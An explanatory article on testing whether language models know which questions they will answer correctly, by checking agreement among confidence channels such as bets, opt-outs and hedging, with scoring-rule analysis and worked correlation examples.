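# Agreement between elicitation methods as a test of what a language model knows about itself

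## What does agreement between channels test?

Agreement between elicitation methods is one way to examine whether a large language model has self-knowledge, meaning the ability to tell which questions it will answer correctly. A researcher asks the model the same questions several times, measures its confidence in a different way each time, and checks whether the measurements agree. This reasoning dates back to psychological testing in the 1950s. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a preprint about a benchmark of 16 models, applies it to language models. It defines the Metacognitive Convergence Index (MCI) as the mean of the ten pairwise correlations among five methods.

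Psychologists treat this kind of self-knowledge as part of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on language models and finds no agreed definition of the term. Some papers use it for a model that revises its own answer, others for a model that changes strategy when the task changes. Whether a model can tell which questions it will get right is a narrower question and easier to test, because researchers can compare the model's confidence on each question with whether it answered correctly.

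One of Wang's prompts asks a question, such as which river runs through Tbilisi, and then asks the model to bet 1 to 10 points on its answer. The model gains the points it bet if the answer is right and loses them if it is wrong. A second prompt asks the same question but gives 3 points for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one, and gives a guaranteed 1 point for writing SKIP. To maximize its expected score under this second prompt, the model should answer whenever its chance *p* of being right is above one half, since 3*p* − (1 − *p*) exceeds 1 only when *p* exceeds 0.5. The simplest prompt contains only the question, and a program counts the hedging phrases in the reply. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the model cannot copy its confidence from an earlier reply.

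The question about the river is an item. A channel is a way of eliciting the model's confidence, and a confidence signal is the value a channel gives for one item, such as a bet of 9, an answer instead of a skip, or a response without hedges. A convergence index is a single number that summarizes how much the channels agree across many items.

### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and agreement

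Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right, regardless of its confidence. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its success rate. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers to which it gives 75% confidence are right. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on items the model gets right than on those it gets wrong. Channels agree when they rank the same items high and the same items low in confidence, whether or not the model got those items right.

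Discrimination needs its own measure. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warned that a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy shifts with response bias, such as a general habit of reporting high confidence. A common alternative is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 1 when confidence separates correct from wrong answers perfectly and 0.5 when it does not separate them at all.

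A model can have calibration without discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest case, a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence can also discriminate without being well calibrated. Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.778 but was too high throughout.

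Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something close to the constant forecaster in real data. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of the consensus among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). It also had about half the resolution, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones (0.032 against 0.064). The models got 28% of these questions right, and their stated confidence, after calibration, stayed close to 28% for nearly every question.

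The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to anyone who wants to filter out errors. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), using a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. Self-knowledge, meaning the ability to tell which questions one will get right, is a matter of discrimination. Papers use these terms differently, though. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for whether confidence puts items in the right order, which most other authors would call discrimination or sensitivity.

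### Why researchers look for agreement

Agreement can be measured without an answer key, which accuracy, calibration and discrimination all require. Wang's formula for the MCI contains only the confidence signals, so a researcher could in principle compute it on questions that nobody has yet answered. Answer keys also take work to produce and can contain errors. In MIRROR, language models wrote the questions, and a question stayed in the set if at least two of three verifier models picked the same answer. Wang warns that some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

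Using several channels also protects against a result that depends on one prompt, which is the reason Wang gives for using five. Ghosh and colleagues provide good evidence that this worry is justified. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA, and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Before collecting the data, they set 0.60 as the minimum acceptable rank correlation between any two formats. The correlations were 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choice to pass, and −0.069 between the number and the choice to pass.

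Part of the problem was that the numerical replies clustered near the top of the scale, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the items for which they had given 90 or more. A researcher using only the numerical format would have seen models that were almost always confident.

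The format of a test can determine whether a model seems to have any self-knowledge. According to *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), three of Google's Gemma 3 models passed a validity screen when the test let them keep or withdraw an answer, but their stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, had AUROCs of 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565. The tasks differed as well as the formats, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy. Steyvers and Peters suspect that such differences in method partly explain why some studies conclude that language models recognise the limits of their knowledge and others conclude that they do not.

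### From agreement to a common cause

Reasoning from agreement between channels is like a historian's reasoning from agreement between sources. When several sources describe the same event and none copied from another, the most likely explanation is that the event happened. If they all copied from one chronicle, their agreement provides no evidence beyond the chronicle itself.

For channels, the argument can take a simple algebraic form. Suppose that the signal of channel *c* on item *i* is a sum of three parts:

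S_c(i) = a_c · T(i) + M_c(i) + E_c(i)

Here T(i) is whatever about the item affects every channel, and a_c is how strongly channel *c* responds to it. M_c(i) is method variance, the variation caused by the way of asking rather than by what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a model might bet high whenever a question contains a number. E_c(i) is random noise.

Now take two channels whose method parts and noise are unrelated to each other and to T. Their covariance is a_1 · a_2 · Var(T). If the channels rank the items alike, this product is positive, so T varies across items and moves both channels in the same direction. The channels therefore have a common cause. This inference requires the methods to be independent. If the two channels share a quirk, the covariance gains a further term, Cov(M_1, M_2), and they can agree even when no T influences them.

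Even if the independence assumption holds, the algebra does not show what T measures. T may be the model's own chance of being right, in which case the agreement does reflect self-knowledge. It could equally be the length of the question, or how difficult the question is for most models, which would fit the title claim of *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. Telling these apart requires comparing T with the items the model got right, so an answer key is necessary after all. Wang reads a high MCI as a sign of "internally consistent metacognition". Agreement among independent channels is enough to show consistency, but showing metacognition also requires this comparison.

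### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

This logic comes from Campbell and Fiske's (1959) paper on personality and ability tests, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observed that every test combines a trait, such as honesty, with a method, such as ratings by classmates, and that people's scores differ partly because of each. Psychologists had known about this problem since 1920, when E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He thought the qualities themselves could not reasonably be so closely connected, and attributed the correlation to a halo effect in the ratings.

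Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. Validity, in their account, is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. They treated the two as regions of a continuum because methods can be more or less independent. For a language model, sending the same betting prompt twice tests reliability, and comparing bets with hedging phrases tests convergent validity, or whether different measures of the same thing agree. Comparing two wordings of a request for confidence falls somewhere in between.

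They also asked for discriminant validity, evidence that measures of different things do not agree. One of their examples is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, which looks like modest convergence. But they correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task. So although the three subtests did agree, their agreement gave no reason to believe in a separate trait of social intelligence.

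Campbell and Fiske arranged the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows both kinds of evidence at once. The smallest useful matrix has two traits and two methods. The example below uses part of a 1934 data set they reprinted, which measured courtesy and honesty in schoolchildren by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test.

| | Courtesy, ratings | Honesty, ratings | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
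|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, ratings | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, ratings | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | **0.13** | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold figures are correlations between different measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske required four things of such a matrix:

- The bold figures should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
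- Each should exceed the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method, here 0.14 and 0.06.
- Each should preferably also exceed the correlations between different traits under one method, here 0.74 and 0.27.
- The pattern of relations among traits should be the same throughout the matrix, which only becomes informative with three or more traits.

Campbell and Fiske's verdict on the full set of schoolchildren's data was "almost total invalidity". Courtesy measured by one method correlates at 0.13 with courtesy measured by the other, and at 0.14 with honesty measured by the other. Classmates' ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.74, nearly as high as the reliability of either rating. As Campbell and Fiske point out, the low reliability of the word test lowers every correlation that involves it, but this cannot explain why courtesy correlates as strongly with honesty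 as with courtesy when the method changes.

Marsh et al. have worked on an extended version of the framework, and *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the original criteria to personas played by language models. Campbell and Fiske correlated scores across people. Applying their framework to self-knowledge requires correlating signals across items for a single model instead, as a convergence index does, so the "trait" becomes the model's chance of success on each item.

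A convergence index corresponds to only the bold figures, which cover one trait measured by several methods, with no second trait for comparison. Campbell and Fiske often saw such partial results in the literature of their day and thought they tended to hide how poor the measurements were, because without a second trait, a high correlation might come from the trait or from what the methods share.

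### Agreement and correctness can come apart

A small invented example shows how little the index alone determines. Three models each answer items 1 and 2 correctly and items 3 and 4 incorrectly. Each model has three channels: a bet, the option to skip, and the number of hedging phrases, where fewer hedges mean more confidence. A tie counts as half in the AUROC.

| Model | Channel | Item 1 (right) | Item 2 (right) | Item 3 (wrong) | Item 4 (wrong) | AUROC |
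|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bet | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A | Skip option | answers | answers | skips | skips | 1 |
| A | Hedges | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | Bet | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | Skip option | skips | skips | answers | answers | 0 |
| B | Hedges | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Bet | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | Skip option | answers | skips | skips | answers | 0.5 |
| C | Hedges | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

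The channels agree perfectly in both model A and model B, but A's are right, while each of B's indicates confidence on exactly the items that the model gets wrong. The index, which is the mean rank correlation between channels, is 1 for both models and so doesn't distinguish them. A real model might behave more like B on questions about popular misconceptions, where it produces the wrong answer easily and its reply shows no sign of doubt. In model C, every pair of channels has a correlation of 0, so the index is also 0, even though the bets separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

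Campbell and Fiske anticipated cases like C and advised against drawing hasty conclusions when methods fail to converge. Perhaps neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Wang attributes a low MCI to "channel-specific artifacts", which is compatible with all three possibilities.

Some real models resemble model C. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study centred on Google's Gemma 3 4B, cites earlier experiments with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same items where the models' stated confidence was near chance. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Qwen models. The internal probe and the consensus among sampled answers agreed moderately in most of their tests, but raw stated confidence had a correlation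 of 0.086 with these signals.

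## Which channels can be compared, and are they independent?

Ghosh and colleagues compared a probe of the model's activations before it had written anything, the consensus among ten finished answers, and the model's stated confidence, which it picked from a list of labels. Channels differ in what they measure, in the values they can return, and in whether they concern a question in general or one particular answer. These differences limit how closely two channels can agree, even for a model with perfect self-knowledge.

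### What each channel asks

| Channel | What the model receives | Value | When the channel is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A request for a number or label | A percentage, or a label such as "Likely" | Usually after an answer |
| Bet | The question and a request to stake points on the answer | Points staked | After an answer |
| Opt-out | The question, with payoffs for answering and for declining | Answers or declines | Before an answer |
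| Choice of task | A hard and an easy question with different payoffs | Hard or easy | Before an answer |
| Tool use | The question and a list of tools | Which tools it calls, if any | Before the final answer |
| Hedging | The question alone | Number of hedging phrases | Within the answer |
| Token probability | The question alone | Probability of the answer's words or option letter | As the model writes the answer |
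| P(True) | The question and a proposed answer | Probability that the answer is right | After an answer |
| P(IK), for "I know" | The question alone, without a proposed answer | Probability that the model knows the answer | Before an answer |
| Agreement among samples | The question, several times over | How far the answers agree | After several answers |
| Probe on hidden states | The question, sometimes with an answer | Output of a classifier trained on activations | Before or after an answer |

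In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), the model answered an arithmetic question and then stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers also fine-tuned a version that used words, and found that arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a prompt that gave a probability range for each of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The meaning of a label depends on the training or the prompt, so the same word in two studies may stand for different levels of confidence.

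MIRROR's five channels are the bet, the opt-out, the choice of task, tool use and hedging. All of them need only the model's text, so they work with commercial models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities. In the choice of task, a right answer to the hard question earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 3, while a right answer to the easy question earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The model writes A or B and then answers only the question it chose. The tool prompt offers a simulated calculator, a web search, an expert to consult and a flag for human review. The model can call several of these or none, and the prompt states no penalty for calling them.

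Hedging requires the most interpretation, because the model hasn't been asked how sure it is. Wang counts hedges and caveats and measures the length of the reply. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three other ways to turn hedges into numbers: using values that human annotators assigned to each expression, learning a conversion from a small set of examples, or having another language model judge the expression in context. The words are also vague. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A model's hedging may also reflect the style it learned in training more than its uncertainty about the question.

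Steyvers and Peters call stated confidence explicit and measures based on token probabilities implicit. For a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option letter, and the implicit measure can be the highest of these probabilities or their entropy, which is larger when the probability is spread over more options. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used entropy only for multiple-choice questions, because the same free-text answer can be worded in many ways.

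P(True) and P(IK) come from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Its researchers trained models to predict P(IK), whereas Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked the model whether it knew the answer. Moon read both P(True) and P(IK) from the probabilities of two option letters and averaged over both orders of the options. Moon recalibrated each value on questions with known answers before treating it as a probability of being correct.

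The right value for a channel depends on whether it comes before or after the answer. Suppose a model, asked which river runs through Tbilisi, names the Kura in 60% of its replies and the Rioni in the other 40%. The Kura is correct, so before the model answers, its chance of being right is 0.6, and a perfect P(IK) would equal that. If it then answers "the Rioni", a perfect P(True) for that answer would be 0. The boundary between before and after is less clear for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may already have found an answer by the time they decide to skip.

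### What the payoffs reward

Some channels state payoffs, which makes it possible to work out what an ideal respondent would do, meaning one that knows its chance *p* of being right and maximizes its expected score. In MIRROR's betting prompt, a bet of *w* points gains *w* with probability *p* and loses *w* otherwise, so its expected gain is

*wp* − *w*(1 − *p*) = *w*(2*p* − 1).

Each extra point staked raises the expected gain when *p* is above 0.5 and lowers it when *p* is below 0.5, so the best bet is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. An ideal respondent would bet 10 at both *p* = 0.55 and *p* = 0.95, and would never have a reason to bet anything between 1 and 10. Wang writes that the rule "incentivizes higher wagers on confident answers", but the best bet rises with confidence only at *p* = 0.5, where it jumps from 1 to 10. MIRROR's documentation elsewhere describes the bet as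 either high or low, which doesn't match the prompt's scale of 1 to 10 but does match what the payoffs reward.

An opt-out rule has a similar threshold. If a right answer gains *R*, a wrong one loses *L*, and declining gives a sure *S*, answering is better when *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*, or

*p* > (*S* + *L*) / (*R* + *L*).

For MIRROR's opt-out, this gives the 0.5 threshold worked out earlier, which is also where the best bet changes. The threshold under Ghosh and colleagues' rule was 2/3.

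In the choice of task, the hard question has an expected score of 5*p*(hard) − 3(1 − *p*(hard)) = 8*p*(hard) − 3, and the easy one has an expected score of *p*(easy). The hard one is the better choice when

*p*(hard) > (3 + *p*(easy)) / 8.

The threshold rises from 0.375, if the model is sure to fail the easy question, to 0.5, if the model is sure to answer it correctly. Wang states that all five channels use the same underlying question, but this prompt needs two, and the model's choice depends on its chance of answering each correctly. The table gives the ideal responses at five values of *p*, assuming the model has a 0.8 chance of answering the easy question correctly.

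| Chance *p* on the item | MIRROR's bet | MIRROR's opt-out | Opt-out with +1, −2 or 0 | Choice of task, with the item as the hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | skips | passes | easy |
| 0.45 | 1 | skips | passes | easy |
| 0.55 | 10 | answers | passes | hard |
| 0.70 | 10 | answers | answers | hard |
| 0.95 | 10 | answers | answers | hard |

Each channel gives a yes or no, so if a model had a better than even chance on every item, an ideal respondent would bet 10 and answer every time, and neither channel would show which items were harder for the model. The row for 0.55 shows that channels with different thresholds can have different ideal responses, which lowers the correlation between them.

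MIRROR's tool prompt sets no confidence threshold for using a tool. If a tool might help and using it carries no penalty, an ideal respondent maximizing its accuracy should use it however confident it is. Suppose instead that a right answer earned 1 point, using the tool carried a penalty of *k* points, and the model would answer correctly with probability *q* with the tool and *p* without it. The model should then use the tool when *q* − *k* is greater than *p*. But *q* depends on the tool and the question, since a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with questions about social situations. A tool call therefore reflects the model's estimate of *q* as well as its confidence in its own answer.

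Ackerman's Delegate Game has a clearer rule. The model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. It tries to maximize the team's correct answers, so it should answer when it is more likely than the teammate to be right.

### Proper and improper scoring rules

To get a graded value from an ideal respondent, a researcher needs a different kind of payoff. A scoring rule pays for a reported probability according to what turns out to be true. As *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) explains, a rule is proper if the expected score is highest when the report equals the true probability, and strictly proper if it is highest only then. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the report and the outcome, is strictly proper. If the true chance is *p* and the report is *r*, the expected penalty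 is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest at *r* = *p*. The logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Accuracy isn't, because it depends only on which answer the respondent favours, not how strongly.

Wang acknowledges that MIRROR's betting rule is "not strictly proper". If a bet of 10 stands for a probability of 1, the rule isn't proper in the weaker sense either, since the best bet for a model with a 70% chance of being right is 10, not 7. This matters for MIRROR's calibration figures because Wang scales the bets to run from 0 to 1 and treats them as predicted probabilities. An ideal respondent with a 70% chance of being right on every item would always bet 10. Its scaled confidence would be 1, so its calibration error and Brier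 score would both be 0.3, whereas honestly reporting 0.7 would give a Brier score of 0.21. Applying the Brier score afterwards doesn't remove the prompt's incentive to bet 10.

Changing the payoffs can make a bet strictly proper. For example, the model could choose a stake *s* from 0 to 1, gaining 2*s* − *s*² for a right answer and losing *s*² for a wrong one. If its probability of being right is *p*, its expected gain is 2*ps* − *s*², which is highest at *s* = *p*. With a 70% chance of being right, a stake of 0.7 has an expected gain of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for a stake of 1.

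Another solution is to repeat the opt-out with several thresholds. Moon points out that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. If an ideal respondent answers when the threshold is 0.75 and declines when it is 0.9, its chance of being correct lies between the two.

These calculations assume that the respondent cares only about the expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a rule that is proper for such a respondent, including a quadratic rule like the Brier score, can fail for one that dislikes risk. If the researcher knows how the respondent values money, adjusting the payments can restore the incentive to be honest, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how a language model values points in a prompt.

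In studies of people that use post-decision wagering, participants make a choice and then bet on whether it was right. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of such methods, proponents of wagering argued that people find betting intuitive and that the desire for money makes them less likely to withhold knowledge they are unsure of. But bets also depend on how people weigh gains and losses, according to *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. In the gambling experiments in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, participants bet more after a run of losses, but their confidence ratings did not rise in the same way.

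Loss aversion can also create different thresholds for two channels that would otherwise share one. A respondent that weights losses twice as heavily as gains should bet high in MIRROR only when *p* − 2(1 − *p*) is positive, so *p* must exceed 2/3. It should answer under MIRROR's opt-out rule when 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, so *p* must exceed 0.6. At *p* = 0.63, it would answer the question but bet as little as possible.

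### Do models follow the payoffs?

A model gains nothing by earning points that are only mentioned in a prompt. One of the prompts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a statement that the model's probability estimates about a patient will be evaluated by the Brier score, and another is for the same estimates but doesn't mention a score. In training, the score changes the model itself. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence values, then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty.

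Moon tested whether models respond to a stated threshold, using a scoring rule that Kalai et al. proposed. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above *t*. The main tests covered 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

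A lack of self-knowledge cannot fully explain this result, because the models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. For models of this size, a refusal to answer may mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. Larger models may do better. In Kalai et al., four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

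Ackerman found that nearly all models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate, as they should. Some still answered many questions themselves when the teammate had been right every time, although their own answers could not be expected to be more accurate.

In practice, models can bet more on some predictions than on others, even at one-to-one odds. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, and stake between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, compared with 99% (168 of 170) for those with stakes of 40,000 or more.

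Todasco's design gave the models a limited budget, and so a reason to vary their stakes that is absent from MIRROR. Each model started with 1,000,000 coins, enough for the maximum stake on only ten of its 150 predictions in a round, so it did best to save that stake for the predictions it was surest of. The models also received feedback after each round. The result suggests that a limited budget can make bets more informative, but it does not show self-knowledge, because the models were betting on other models' answers.

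### What "independent" means

Wang calls MIRROR's channels independent because each uses a fresh context, so one reply cannot influence another. The signals can still be statistically dependent, because the channels share the model's weights, its training and the text of the question. If the signals were statistically independent, the MCI would be zero apart from chance.

The condition that matters is that the channels' errors should be unrelated once self-knowledge is held fixed. Let K(i) be the model's information about its own chance of being right on item *i*. This is narrower than the T(i) of the earlier formula, which stood for anything that affects every channel. The covariance between two signals then splits into two parts:

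Cov(S₁, S₂) = E[Cov(S₁, S₂ | K)] + Cov(E[S₁ | K], E[S₂ | K])

The first part is the average covariance among items with the same K, and the second comes from differences in K between items. If the first part is zero, all the agreement comes from K. But long questions might make a model both hedge and skip, even when it is as likely to be right as on short ones. The first part would then be positive, and the channels would agree for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge.

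A habit that affects every item equally is harmless in this respect, because a model that bets two points too high on every item still ranks them in the same order, unless its bets reach the top of the scale. Habits that vary with the item, such as extra caution about medical topics, are a problem when they affect more than one channel.

Some pairs of channels are dependent by design. Agreement among samples estimates the same probabilities that the token channel reads directly. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.7, about seven out of ten samples will be A, as long as the sampling uses those probabilities unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether its answer was correct, so the moderate agreement between the probes and the consensus among samples is partly a product of the training.

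For other pairs, independence depends on how the model produces its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. In the second, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. If the first account is right, stated confidence and token probability are nearly the same measurement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

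*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a shared cause other than correctness. In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Residual confidence still predicted the later decision, but it predicted correctness at near chance. Changing the activations associated with stated confidence in Google's Gemma 4 also changed how often it abstained.

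Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a measure of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. If this is right, stated confidence and opting out could agree closely because both reflect that readiness, even on items where it poorly predicts whether the answer is correct. Measuring each in a fresh context would not prevent this, since the same internal state could arise each time the model sees the question.

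Some of MIRROR's channels are probably more independent than others. The bet, the opt-out and the choice of task all offer points, and they form three of the ten pairs in the MCI. If a model's reaction to being offered points varies from item to item, it could raise all three correlations. Hedging and betting have less in common, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge.

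Researchers cannot observe K directly, but they can control for some of the other influences. Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables are related after allowing for others. The controls included question length, the share of non-alphabetic characters, the topic and, for some models, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These controls can remove effects of the question's wording and general difficulty, but not the effect of an internal tendency that influences both channels and doesn't correspond to any visible feature of the question.

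### When the channels concern different answers

Separate contexts are also a problem because the model may answer the same question differently in each. It might bet 9 points on the Kura in one conversation and write "perhaps the Rioni" in another. Each level of confidence would suit its answer, but a convergence index would count the two as disagreement.

Models often change their answer to a question between channels. In the Delegate Game, when models chose to answer a question themselves, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, and weaker models were less consistent. In MIRROR, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 49.9% of questions when given only the question and on 76.7% when it also had to bet. If these figures cover the same questions, Wang's program must have marked at least 26.8% of them differently in the two channels. Some of this difference may come from the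 marking, since a program can find an answer more easily in a fixed format than in free text.

To test the effect of the format, Wang asked three models for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a bet. Average accuracy was 56.6% with the question alone, 60.6% with the rating and 70.7% with the bet. So the format accounts for only part of the gain from betting, and asking for a bet seems to change the answers as well as the confidence in them.

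One remedy is to fix the answer first. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows the model its own earlier answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, as P(True) also does. This works for stated confidence and could work for bets, but not for channels such as P(IK) or the choice between tasks, which are meant to come before any answer. Moon instead repeated the comparison between models' decisions and P(True) twice, once using only the items where the answer had stayed the same and once marking each reply by the answer it contained. The results changed with how Moon handled the differing answers.

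## How is agreement turned into one number?

The signals for a convergence index form a table with a row for each item and a column for each channel. To reduce the table to one number, a researcher adjusts the columns so that higher values mean the same thing in each, measures how well each pair of columns agrees, and averages over the pairs. The researcher also estimates how much the result depends on which items happened to be in the test.

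A high bet indicates confidence, but a high number of hedging phrases indicates doubt, so the researcher has to reverse one of them, for example by putting a minus sign before the hedge counts. Tool calls need reversing too. The researcher codes the opt-out as 1 for answering and 0 for skipping, and the choice of task as 1 for the hard question and 0 for the easy one. Reply length, which Wang records along with the hedges, has no obvious direction, because a long reply may be full of caveats or may explain a correct answer in detail. The researcher should settle the directions before looking at the data, because picking whichever direction gives the higher correlation will produce some agreement even between columns of random numbers.

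Wang defines the MCI of a model *m* as

MCI(*m*) = (ρ₁₂ + ρ₁₃ + ρ₁₄ + … + ρ₄₅) / 10

where ρ₁₂ is Spearman's rank correlation between the signals of channels 1 and 2, and the sum covers all ten pairs of the five channels. To calculate Spearman's correlation, the researcher replaces each value with its rank within its channel, gives tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. The result is 1 if the two channels put the items in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

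Before this step, Wang scales every signal to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the channel's lowest value and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest. This min-max scaling cannot change the MCI, because Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, and a bet of 9 still ranks above a bet of 7 after scaling. Scaling would matter if a program scaled hedges, caveats and length separately and then added them to make one signal, since it would affect how much each counted.

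### A worked example

Suppose a model has three channels and six items. A rank of 6 stands for the most confidence.

| Item | Bet | Opt-out | Hedges | Rank by bet | Rank by opt-out | Rank by hedges (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | answers | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | answers | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | skips | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5 | answers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | skips | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
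| 6 | 2 | skips | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |

The model answers three items, which share ranks 4, 5 and 6, so each gets a rank of 5. The mean rank in every channel is 3.5. For the bet and the opt-out, subtracting 3.5 from every rank and multiplying the two differences for each item gives 3.75, 2.25, −0.75, −0.75, 2.25 and 3.75, which add up to 10.5. The squared differences add up to 17.5 for the bet and 13.5 for the opt-out. The correlation is therefore

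10.5 / √(17.5 × 13.5) = 0.68.

The same calculation gives 7.5 / √(17.5 × 16.5) = 0.44 for the bet and the hedges, and 1.5 / √(13.5 × 16.5) = 0.10 for the opt-out and the hedges. The index is the mean of the three correlations, 0.41. If the researcher had forgotten to reverse the hedges, two of them would have been negative and the index would have been 0.05.

### What counts as agreement

Spearman's correlation rewards channels for ranking items in the same order. Other coefficients define agreement differently.

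| Coefficient | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | Similar ranks |
| Kendall's tau-b | Pairs of items that both channels put in the same order |
| Tetrachoric correlation | Similar hidden signals behind two sets of yes/no answers |
| Cohen's kappa | The same category, more often than by chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same or nearby categories, across any number of channels |
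| Intraclass correlation | The same value, or the same value apart from a constant difference |
| Kendall's W | Similar ranks, across all channels at once |
| Share of the first eigenvalue | One weighted combination of the channels that captures most of their variation |

Kendall's tau-b compares items two at a time. A pair of items is concordant if both channels give the same item more confidence, and discordant if they favour different items. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ pairs that each channel can tell apart,

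tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*₁ × *N*₂).

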